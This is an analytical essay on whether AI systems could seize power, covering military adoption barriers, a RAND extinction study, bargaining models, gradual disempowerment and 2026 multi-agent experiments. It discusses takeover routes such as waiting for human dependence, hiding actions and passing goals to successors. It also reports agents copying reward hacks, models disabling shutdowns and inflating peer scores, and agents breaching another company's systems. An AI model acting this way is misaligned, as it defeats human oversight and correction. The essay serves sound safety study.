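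An earlier paper, Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), sorts the causes of delay into eight groups: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. The Army, for example, took twelve years to replace its fitness test. In 2023, the Pentagon announced a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline it had delivered only hundreds of drones.

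Some of the technical problems are specific to war, because the enemy tries to make the AI fail. US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues more broadly that commercial AI succeeds under stable institutional conditions that may not exist in war.

The same Steckler paper also contains evidence that change can be faster. He expects a total war against an equal opponent to lower most, but not all, of the barriers. In 2025 a small American firm won a contract to produce a cheap attack drone, which was flying in combat less than a year later. Software can spread even faster. According to *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, the Pentagon's internal platform for generative AI reached 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of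 the department's people, in about six months, and they created 100,000 AI agents. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that armed forces will adopt agents for logistics, maintenance and cyber operations over the next few years.

These figures don't refute Steckler, because using a chatbot for paperwork is very different from giving it command of weapons. But they suggest that an army could come to rely on AI long before it replaces its helicopters. In the war with Iran, AI helped American officers choose targets. An official said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the system could process from under a hundred a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds. If an analyst took half an hour to check each target, the daily list would need more than 300 analysts working eight-hour shifts.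 An army could employ that many, but it would be under pressure to check less. An AI that shaped the orders would have some power over the helicopters even though it couldn't fly them.

Steckler concedes that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but he thinks a takeover is improbable because so many unlikely things would have to happen together. This is true of each route, but an AI would need only one route to work, and its chances depend more on how hard each obstacle is than on how many there are. Suppose that each of the three routes depends on three independent conditions. If every condition has a 20% chance, each route has a 0.8% chance, and the chance that at least one works is about 2.4%. If every condition has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one route works is about 33%. The conditions are also unlikely to be independent, since an AI clever enough to overcome one obstacle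 would probably be better at overcoming the others.

### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, which advises the American government on security, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis. They examined only whether an AI could exterminate humanity, not whether it would want to.

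Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarises the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

| Threat | Could it cause extinction? | Reason or main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone or ruin all the farmland |
| Engineered pandemics | Plausibly | The AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves |
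| Ordinary climate change | No | People could move to places that remained habitable, even the poles |
| Deliberate release of much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, in enough quantity | The AI would have to organise industrial production and evade international monitoring |

Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people might not cause extinction, because it would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would need four things: an aim that involved extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer concludes that causing extinction would be immensely difficult but that the idea is not absurd.

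The study is useful evidence against the idea that a superintelligence could kill everyone by accident or with a single clever trick. It is much weaker evidence against a takeover. An AI seeking control would not have to find the last survivors, and if it kept people alive to work for it, it would not need to manage without them. An attack that fell far short of extinction might still destroy every government able to resist. The team also examined only a short list of known threats, so it could not rule out others.

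Vermeer's fourth requirement matches one of Lee's arguments. If everyone at the big internet and telephone companies died, Lee writes, the internet would soon stop working, and any AI that depended on it would stop too. Few if any robots can repair power lines or replace failed servers, and people also have to repair the robots. An AI would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive, at least until machines could do these jobs, but only if it wanted to survive.

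### An AI that waits

These obstacles all apply to an AI that has to seize power from people who resist. The main reply is that the AI could wait until people voluntarily handed over their factories, drones and administration.

Cotra describes how AI might gain control of the physical world as people come to depend on it for protection. Just as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software companies already need it to find and repair security flaws before attackers exploit them. Auditors may need it to catch fraud by AI, and every army may need it to defend against other countries' AI-run armies. In an account that Steckler quotes, Cotra adds that a swarm of rogue agents could gain full control of an AI company as it delegated more of its work. The swarm would then have power over governments and armed forces that depended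 on the company's systems.

In this version, people remove Lee's obstacles for commercial reasons. An electricity company might first ask an AI to schedule repairs, then let it direct the crews, and then replace most of the crews with robots. Each decision saves money, and none looks like giving up control. After fifteen years, few people may remember how to run the grid without the AI.

In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the most successful conquerors of modern times have been corporations, so an AI that sought power would probably create enormous economic value instead of staging a violent uprising. If he is right, a sudden attack is less likely, but the AI could also earn enough trust this way to gain power without attacking.

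#### Robots

Lee admits that a takeover would become more plausible if robots did a large share of the world's physical work, which he thinks could happen within a few decades. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Daniel Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that physical bodies and infrastructure will be the main bottleneck once AGI exists, but he expects the economy to transform rapidly and overcome it. Ball expects that transformation to take decades, because companies replace expensive equipment slowly.

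Much of this disagreement is about growth rates. A million capable robots would become a billion in ten years if their number doubled every year, or in thirty years if it doubled every three. People could build the first robot factories at the usual speed, and robots could then help to build more. The sceptics' examples of slow construction come from economies where the number of workers hardly grew, so they are weaker evidence about the later stages of a robot build-up than about its start.

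#### Human helpers

Until robots are common, an AI would need people to act for it, and Lee doubts that it could get enough of them. People trust old friends and those they meet in person, and an AI has no friends and can't meet anyone. It might trick some people out of money, but he thinks it would need conspirators who kept a secret from their families for months or years.

Ordinary employees' help, however, is easier to get than the loyalty Lee has in mind, because most workers don't need to share their employer's aims or even know them. Someone who installs a server or drives a lorry just needs to get paid. Nate Soares of MIRI suggests in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that AIs that now break rules to get internet access might later seek energy, computing power, or people who trust them and could help them escape.

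Control that depends on people is also easier to lose. Governments can freeze bank accounts, and workers can quit when they find out what they are building. An AI might struggle to win people's obedience through text messages alone, and if it relied on a human leader to speak for it, the followers might become loyal to the leader. These are serious weaknesses in a plan that depends on thousands of people, but they matter less if the AI already runs a respected company or ministry whose staff are used to following its instructions.

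#### Copies

Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, by the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. Even if each were only about as capable as a person, enough of them could earn money, do research, recruit human allies and break into computer systems. They would need only a modest amount of property safe from shutdown.

This directly answers Grace by replacing the lone genius with a society of copies. But the copies need chips and a constant supply of electricity, and a large data centre is easy to notice. The hardest part of the plan is being "safe from shutdown". An AI might achieve this most easily by running on computers that people didn't want to switch off, which again means waiting until people depended on it.

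#### The cost of waiting

An AI may not be able to wait long to act. Its developers may discover what it wants and retrain it, and they release a new model every few months, which may have different goals. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI has to compare its chance of success with what it would lose by failing and what it could gain by cooperating. A weak system that expected to be replaced in six months might choose a bad plan now over a good one in twenty years, and its attempt would warn people. It might instead try to pass its goals on to its successor, which would be much harder to detect.

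#### Routes that nobody has thought of

Lee was surprised that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* spends less than three pages on how a takeover might work. Bostrom argues that the details are unknowable because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict who will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves.

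This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects a takeover only because they can't picture one. People in 1900 could not have described a cyberattack. But the chess comparison assumes that both sides start with the same pieces, and a grandmaster with only a king and two pawns will usually lose to a beginner with a full set. The possibility of an unknown route also isn't strong evidence for a takeover. If it were, no fact about the physical world could count against one. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* calls quick objections to the danger "hand-wavey" but admits that "so too is the sketch of the problem".

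### Would defence keep up?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that in many AI takeover stories, only the attacker's technology improves. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) discusses a well-known scenario in which AIs win people's trust and then kill them. Buterin argues that a world with AI this powerful would also have much better medicine, earlier detection of outbreaks and cleaner indoor air. AI could find security flaws for defenders as well as attackers, and personal assistants could warn their owners about attempted manipulation. An AI would have more reason to cooperate if an attack were less likely to succeed.

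The argument corrects a bias in how people write such scenarios. Its weakness is that someone has to install the defences. If the Army needs twelve years to change a fitness test, putting new air filters into millions of buildings could also take a long time. The sceptics' evidence about slow change applies to defence as much as to attack, and an attacker can choose when to strike and pick the weakest target.

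Cotra fears that people may have to rely on the leading AI for protection from it. If so, better defensive systems would give that AI more control. Buterin's argument is most convincing for protections that work regardless of what any AI does, such as clean air, or that run on AI from an independent source.

Lee suggests the simplest protection of this kind, which is to put the computers that control power stations and other dangerous equipment on separate networks and keep human workers on site. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 200,000 Ukrainians, and utility workers restored it within a few hours by bypassing the computers. Lee rightly finds this reassuring, but the workers could do it only because they still knew how to run the grid by hand.

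### How much, how soon, and would anyone notice?

Lee and Cotra reach different conclusions, but neither thinks an AI could rule the world from a data centre that depends on human electricians. Both think it might if machines ran the power stations, the factories and the army. They disagree about how much control people will hand over to machines, how quickly, and whether people could take it back.

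How quickly AI gains control seems to depend on the kind of work. It is already taking control of office work within months, as the Pentagon's platform shows, but is gaining control of weapons much more slowly. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, told Rodriguez that competition will eventually push people out of military decisions because they are too slow, but that this will take decades. Control of the physical economy will probably shift most slowly, unless robots begin to build robots.

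Lee concludes that a takeover would happen gradually over decades, with "plenty of time to change course". Steckler similarly expects the world to become more alert to the dangers while the physical bottlenecks last. Both assume that people will recognise the danger and that changing course will still be practical, but neither assumption is certain to hold. A country that removed AI from its army would fear that its rivals had not, and a company that removed it from its factories might go bankrupt.

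People can also miss warning signs that are easy to detect. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI had monitors that would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, but the monitors were not running during the evaluations. A company can correct that mistake, and a secret robot army would be much harder to overlook than a digital attack because it would need land, metal and electricity.

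A gradual takeover would give monitors less to detect. If companies order the robots, governments approve them and the AI does its job well, nothing has to happen in secret before the AI stops obeying. People could instead test how dependent they have become by switching the AI off for a day and seeing whether the staff can still run a power station.

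## Would many rival AIs keep one another in check, and keep people safe?

An AI that could seize weapons or factories might not try if other AIs were strong enough to make the attempt too risky. Omohundro relied on this reasoning in 2007 when he suggested that AIs could monitor one another, and sceptics who expect a multipolar outcome rely on it today. The argument depends on what each AI would gain from peace, and peace among AIs would protect people only if it also extended to them.

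### When an attempt is worth the risk

Suppose an AI wants power and has a chance p of seizing it. The AI gains by trying if

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of peace

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the AI and failing is worth 0. If peace is worth 20, the AI gains by trying to win only if p, its probability of winning, is above 0.2. If peace is worth 60, p has to be above 0.6.

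Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, used this kind of comparison to argue that AIs with an uncertain chance of defeating humanity are less threatening than the usual arguments about very powerful AIs suggest. An AI that is less likely to win also has less reason to try. Shulman suggested building AIs whose wants take few resources to satisfy. An AI that wants one data centre in which to calculate pi might get 95% of what it wants by cooperating, so it would need a 95% chance of victory before it rebelled. An AI that values every unit of resources equally, and gets 1% of the world's resources in peacetime, would rebel if its chance of victory were above 1%.

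Deterrence also requires that a failed attack leave an AI worse off than keeping the peace would, so it has little effect on an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon anyway.

When an AI attempts a takeover depends on how it expects its chance of success to change. Suppose success is worth 100 to it, failure 0 and peace 10, and it has a 15% chance of success today. If it expects that chance to rise to 50% next year, it does better to wait. If it expects stronger rivals to cut the chance to 5%, it does better to act now, because an attempt is worth 15, which is more than peace, and its chance won't improve later. So rivals make a late, well-prepared takeover less likely, but they can provoke an early attempt that will probably fail.

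*Defect or Cooperate*, an online essay, considers ten AIs of about equal power, any of which might turn on the others. In the worst case, their goals are completely incompatible, and each AI values only the tenth of the world it controls. Peace then gives each AI a tenth of the value it would get from controlling everything. If an AI's chance of beating the other nine is proportional to its strength, it has about a one-in-ten chance of winning everything. Fighting therefore has about the same expected value as peace, and any damage from the war makes peace the better choice. The essay adds that peace may be worth more than this, because some uses of resources would serve several AIs at once.

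*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that peace between people and an AI is stable only if the AI would be worse off fighting, because otherwise people who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first. But according to the paper, working out an AI's incentives is computationally intractable in general, so people might attack an AI that would have kept the peace, or trust one that would not.

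### Why rivals fight over what they could divide

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over. In his example, two states have to divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than $30.

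More generally, if one side wins with probability p and the costs of war are c₁ for that side and c₂ for the other, both prefer peace whenever the first side's share lies between

p − c₁ and p + c₂

The existence of such a range supports the hope that AIs will keep the peace, but it doesn't guarantee the weaker side a good deal. If an AI has a 90% chance of beating humanity and war would cost it $20, it will accept any split that gives it at least $70, so people can get up to $30. If its chance is 99% and war would cost it only $1, people can get at most $2.

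In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI. He limits it to AIs roughly as powerful as humans, because a much stronger AI would not need to bargain with people, just as people don't need to bargain with ants.

Even when a bargain exists, the two sides may fail to reach it. In Fearon's example, if both sides are certain of victory, each expects $80 from a war, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. They can't solve this by telling each other how strong they are, because each has a reason to exaggerate. Goldstein expects this problem to be worse between AIs and people than between countries. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of victory, and there are no past wars between AIs and people to learn from. People who think of AI as a tool may not realise that they need to bargain with it.

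The other obstacle is that neither side may be able to trust the other's promises. Suppose people and an AI share $100 a year for ten years, and a war would destroy a fifth of whatever remained and give the rest to the winner. People have a 70% chance of winning now, so they could expect $560 from an immediate war. Both sides would prefer a peace that gave people $650 and the AI $350. But the AI is improving, and next year it will have an 80% chance of winning. It could then expect $576 from a war over the remaining $900, so it would leave people at most $324. Even if it gave them all of the first year's $100, they would end up with at most $424, less than the $560 they could expect from attacking now.

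States have faced the same choice. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 before Iraq could build a weapon. The terms of a settlement between people and an AI might shift the balance of power. An AI that agreed to an off-switch would become weaker, and one that people allowed to improve itself would become stronger. Either concession would change what each side could demand next.

Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that bargaining can still prevent war if power shifts gradually. Christiano's slow takeoff could therefore help prevent war as well as allow time for safety research. If capabilities jump, people and AIs may both conclude that they have to strike first.

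### Law, property and trade

Courts solve the problem of trust among people, and Hanson told Yudkowsky that AIs would need laws too. If strong AIs could rob people without punishment, weaker AIs would have to wonder whether they were next. Hanson has compared this to choosing a country to move to. Most people would care more about whether they could earn a living and keep their property there than about whether its citizens shared their values.

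However, a legal system can protect its members strictly and exclude everyone else. European settlers in North America enforced contracts and land titles among themselves while they took land from Native Americans. Taking that land did not make the settlers' own property insecure, because everybody could see who counted as a member. AIs could draw the same kind of line between themselves and people even more easily.

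Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law should include AIs before AIs can exclude people. Today an AI is its developer's property, and the developer has every reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals are even partly wrong, so the AI has every reason to resist. The two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked.

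They argue that two obvious remedies fail. Threatening to punish an AI achieves little if it already expects to be switched off. A promise never to switch it off is hard to believe because people could change their minds, and keeping that promise would help the AI only by leaving people worse off.

They propose instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Courts could enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment. They couldn't enforce a contract in which humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other, because the victims of a breach would not be around to sue. Each small deal would leave both sides a little richer, and an AI that destroyed humanity would lose all future deals. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of winning 100, and trade is worth 5 a year. The attack is then worth 90, the same as 18 years of trade,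 so peace is worth more only if trade lasts longer than that. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

All this assumes that people would have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can either write software worth $1,000 or inspect ten houses, while a person can inspect one. In the time the AI takes to inspect a house, it could write $100 worth of software, so it gains by paying a person anything less than $100 to do the inspection. But if running another copy of the AI costs $10 an hour, the copy can inspect houses for $1 each, and a person competing with it would earn about $1 an hour, which is too little to live on. Comparative advantage also shows only that an AI gains more by trading with people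 than by ignoring them, not that it gains more by trading than by taking their land and electricity.

Despite these limits, the proposal could make a real difference while AIs are still weak enough to need human help. Its advocates accept that conflict could still break out. They think the incentives for peace would outweigh the risk that AIs would use their new rights to gain power.

### Early failures as warnings

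The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who thinks AGI is probably decades away, expects the first AIs that try to take over to fail. *The bullseye framework* argues that all complex programs have bugs and all people have mental flaws, so general AIs will probably have flaws too. Developers will remove the flaws that affect an AI's ordinary work but miss many others. Bobby Fischer's belief in absurd conspiracy theories, for example, did not harm his brilliant chess. A flawed AI might also fail to correct itself. If it were certain the Earth was flat, it would explain away every photograph from space.

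Some of these AIs might also rebel too early because they expected stronger rivals to replace them, as in the calculation above. A failed attempt would lead people to watch AIs more closely and spend more on safety, making the next attempt harder and less likely. Titotal sees a race between making AIs that don't want to conquer the world and making AIs that can, and thinks failed attempts would help the first effort win.

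Clumsy attempts will quite plausibly come before competent ones. But the comparison with Fischer is less comforting than it looks, because companies are deliberately training AIs to plan, find security flaws and manage large projects. An AI would need these skills to take over, so developers will be removing the very weaknesses that would make an attempt fail. A warning also helps only if people act on it in time. If an AI rebels because a stronger one will replace it in three months, people have three months to find out whether the stronger one has the same fault. And the AIs that give warnings will tend to be the desperate or careless ones, since a patient AI with good prospects would give none.

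### Would a singleton fall apart?

If one AI did defeat everybody else, its rule might not last. *God Hates Singletons*, a 2023 essay by Palladium's editor-at-large Wolf Tivy in that magazine, argues that no mind or government can stay united once it has no enemies. A ruler of the whole world would need separate parts to run its industries, armies and regions. Each part would develop its own interests, and without an outside threat, nothing would force the parts to cooperate. The ruler's goals would also drift, because the world it was changing would no longer fit the ideas it started with. Tivy points out that American ideas of liberty have become harder to apply since the eighteenth century, partly because they succeeded.

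He also draws support from mathematics. MIRI spent years trying to design an AI that could prove that its future versions, or its copies, would keep its goals. It ran into results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself, and gave up.

The history of empires partly supports Tivy's argument. But empires are made up of people with different families, ambitions and religions, whereas an AI could run its factories and armies with copies of itself. The mathematical results show that certain guarantees are impossible, but copies might cooperate without them, as people do every day.

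Instability wouldn't help people much either, because a dominant AI could destroy humanity before it lost power. Tivy doesn't think the absence of a singleton would save humanity. He expects a "law of the jungle" among many artificial minds and writes, "If AGI works, it will cause human extinction."

### Rivals that make a deal

The argument that AIs should prefer bargains to wars also implies that rival AIs could bargain with one another over what belongs to people, though sceptics usually picture them as obstacles to one another.

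Cotra gives the example of an American and a Chinese army that both depend on misaligned AIs. Even if the two AIs had different goals, they might cooperate to remove both governments. This happens in one ending of *AI 2027*, the scenario Buterin criticised. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate an apparent peace treaty, under which both countries adopt a new AI that the two AIs designed together. Human leaders believe the new AI will keep the peace for them, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals.

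A story is not evidence that such a deal is likely. Still, the problems Goldstein sees between AIs and people might be smaller between AIs. Two AIs that think in similar ways would find it easier to agree on who would win a war. If each could inspect the other's program, they might also check promises that people could only take on trust. MIRI's failure suggests that perfect guarantees are unattainable, but AIs would only need guarantees good enough to make a deal worthwhile. They would also have to negotiate without their owners noticing, which would be difficult if people monitored and understood their messages.

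#### Shared faults

Several AIs might turn against people without agreeing to do so if the same training mistake had affected them all. Cotra expects armies everywhere to use AIs trained in broadly similar ways, and she thinks such training can easily reward AIs for undermining human control.

Suppose three AIs watch one another, and each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If the causes are independent, the chance that all three are misaligned is 0.1%. If a single fault in their shared training method causes all the misalignment, the chance is 10%. If the shared fault accounts for only half the risk, the chance is about 5%, fifty times as high as with independent causes. The number of AIs matters much less than how differently people made them. Similar training could also give all of them good goals, and people who found a fault in one would have reason to suspect the rest. Experiments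 with groups of AI agents offer some early evidence on whether they expose one another's misconduct or join in.

AIs with good goals could also fail to unite. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* warns that training might produce AIs that value harming rivals for its own sake. Such AIs would mind the losses from a war less and might refuse to join the alliances needed to deter a misaligned AI.

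### A war in which people are bystanders

If rival AIs could not agree, they might fight, and people might not survive the war. The AIs would probably attack one another's power stations, communications and chip factories, which people also depend on. As long as AIs needed human workers, an AI could weaken its rival by killing the people who maintained the rival's machines.

Human wars often stop short of total destruction because both sides recognise the same limits, such as a border, a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein doubts that these limits would carry over to a war between AIs and people, since AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory. Two countries spare each other's cities partly because each has cities to lose, but two AIs at war might have no similar reason to spare the people living around each other's data centres.

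A war could also begin before superintelligence existed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a country that saw its rival about to build a superintelligence might attack while it still could, because it couldn't trust the rival's promises about how it would use its new power. The competition that prevents a singleton could therefore start a war between nuclear powers.

### Losing influence without a takeover

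People could also lose control without a war, a secret deal or any AI that wanted power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, cultures and governments serve human needs fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also serve people because they need human labor and support to function. A government that starves its workers and soldiers eventually collapses. If AI replaces those workers and soldiers, people lose this protection, and nobody knows how much human welfare depends on it because it has never been absent.

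About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of output. Companies make coffee because people want it and have wages to pay for it. If AI does the work, that income goes to whoever owns the AI. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions will also lose business to competitors that let faster AIs decide. And if people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, so employers will need the AI even sooner.

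Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end. In the milder one, people stay comfortable but gradually lose influence. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 6%, workers would earn as much in total as before but have only a tenth of their former influence over what the economy produced. In the worse one, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford to live, even though the economy is richer than ever.

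Culture has so far depended on people to make it and pass it on. As AIs take over more of the writing, art and even companionship, ideas could spread because they hold attention or suit the AIs' owners, whether or not they are good for anyone. Governments have had to listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes and labour. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to let people vote, and AI would give it new ways to influence their opinions. Oil states offer a rough comparison. Saudi Arabia depends little on taxing its citizens' wages and does not let them elect its rulers, while Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Norway's example suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from, although Norway still needs its citizens to run its hospitals and police.

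The three changes can reinforce one another. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies made rich by AI could use their money to influence both the law and the voters. So Kulveit and colleagues think it would not be enough for every AI to do what its developer intended. An AI that helps a company replace its staff contributes to the problem even when it works as intended.

The main criticism of this account is that it assumes AI progress would continue without interruption while society fell apart and people steadily lost power. *Why do we need social singularity?* finds this assumption throughout the literature on gradual disempowerment. But the people losing power might respond. Companies need customers, data centres need permits, and millions of angry voters who had lost their jobs could elect a government that taxed AI heavily or halted its development. People who still had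 loyal AI assistants could also ask them how to avoid losing influence.

This objection shows that the process isn't inevitable, but people would have a better chance of stopping it early, while governments still need workers and taxpayers and a strike or an election can change what they do. Strikes and elections lose force as AI replaces those people. Countries would also hesitate to slow down alone, for fear that others would gain an economic or military lead. The property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would give AIs a reason to keep the peace, but would also let them legally accumulate the wealth that once gave people their influence.

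### Whom does a balance of power protect?

A balance of power protects those who can fight back and those whom someone powerful wants to defend. Suppose humanity and each of ten AIs are equally strong, but people own half the world's resources, because they owned everything to begin with, and each AI owns 5%. Suppose also that the odds in a war are the ratio of the squares of the two sides' strengths, as in one classic model of battle.

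An AI that attacked all the others would win about 1% of the time, so it would be foolish to risk the 5% of the world's resources it already had. If the ten AIs attacked people together, they would win about 99% of the time, and each could expect nearly 10% of the world's resources. Each AI would gain on average unless the war destroyed almost half of everything. The AIs could also join forces against one of their own, but they would then have only its 5% to divide. People would be the most tempting target because they would own far more than they could defend.

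Something like this happened to Poland. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the country among themselves, partly to prevent any one of them from gaining too much. The balance between the three powers survived, but Poland ceased to exist as an independent state for over a century.

Balances of power have also protected weak countries. In 1839 the great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, since each preferred an independent Belgium to one controlled by a rival. When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, Britain went to war. So the argument against a singleton supports the safety of other AIs more directly than the safety of people. Each AI can resist with its own strength, but once people have lost theirs, they would need at least one powerful AI willing to fight on their side.

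## What AI agents do in groups: experiments and incidents

If people come to depend on some AIs to restrain others, they need to know whether those AIs will do it. Today's agents are too weak to fight for control of the world, but researchers can put them in a group where one misbehaves and see whether the rest stop it, ignore it or join in. In 2026, several groups of agents also misbehaved outside any experiment on the subject, and investigators have reconstructed what they did.

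### Cheating that spreads

The largest study on this question is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and recorded each experiment's design and predictions before running it.

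Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, including a wrong one that every correct program would fail. Suppose a program passes a test only if it returns 5 for 2 + 2. An honest agent submits a program that adds correctly and fails the test, or it reports the mistake. A cheating agent violates its instructions by writing a program that returns 5 for 2 + 2 and adds correctly otherwise.

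Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams, where they could see the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
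| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat without a label, and the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Rejecting a cheat only weakly discouraged other agents from copying it. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. When the label came from an automatic check instead of a reviewer, most agents copied even a rejected cheat. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label may work as permission, which would explain why agents copied accepted cheats most often. Vaid's other explanation is that even a rejected cheat shows agents a method that passes the test when every honest program fails.

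Warnings worked much better when they came early. In one experiment, a single unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 when there was one warning and 2 when there were two.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. After three more rounds, cheating reached 30% where planted honest agents kept silent and 12% where they posted warnings.

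The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of imitation alone. Vaid told 68 agents, which worked alone and saw no cheat, that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, and this led 30 of them to cheat. The models also differed a lot. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't settle which company's models are more honest. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

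### From copying a cheat to seizing power

AIs might fail together instead of checking one another because they were trained similarly. They might also do so because, as Vaid's results show, agents that behave well alone can behave badly once they see one another's work. Suppose that ten agents each have a 7% chance of cheating. If they cheat independently, the chance that all ten cheat is less than one in 300 billion. If every agent sees the first accepted cheat, and each of the others then has a 94% chance of cheating, the chance that all ten cheat is about 30%.

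But copying a cheat is much easier than joining other agents to seize power. An agent that copies a cheat gets a better score on its own task and needs no partner. To seize power together, agents would have to take on different jobs, some to their own disadvantage, hide the plan from people and agree on how to share the result. Vaid's experiments did not test any of this. The cheating also did not become a lasting aim in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. The habit lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70% of agents cheated on the next problem if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not.

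The AI reviewer's record is encouraging for people who want AIs to monitor AIs. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, even though it was another copy of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that cheated so readily as a worker. An agent's job can therefore affect its behaviour as much as its training does. A company that wants agents to check one another probably has to assign some of them to do so, rather than expect teammates to do it unasked.

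### Do models protect one another?

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether a model would protect another model from being shut down. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers gave eight models ordinary office work that would lead to another AI's shutdown if done honestly. For example, a model might have to grade the other AI's poor work or clear a server that held that AI's files. The researchers did not ask the model to protect the other AI, and told it only how the two had worked together in the past.

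All eight models sometimes protected the other AI by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown or copying its files to another server. Some behaved properly only when they thought people were watching. The rate of protection varied by model and situation, reaching as high as 99%. Models protected cooperative AIs more often, but they also protected some they recognised as uncooperative.

The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the cause might be a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". Solidarity would be more worrying, because it would give AIs a reason to side with one another against people. A later replication confirmed that models protect their peers, but the models protected a human employee who would lose their job about as much, which counts against solidarity. For one model, the replication's rates differed from the original ones by more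 than 20 percentage points, so the exact figures are not reliable.

The set-up is also artificial. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes its setting, a fictional company called OpenBrain. The model reads about another AI that is its colleague, learns that this AI is about to be shut down and finds that it can prevent this. A model that has learned from human stories may save the colleague because that is how such stories usually go, or it may suspect a test. The experiment shows that models can put a goal nobody gave them ahead of their instructions, but not how often they would do so in a real company. If they did, the other AI would keep running whether the cause was loyalty or a habit learned from fiction.

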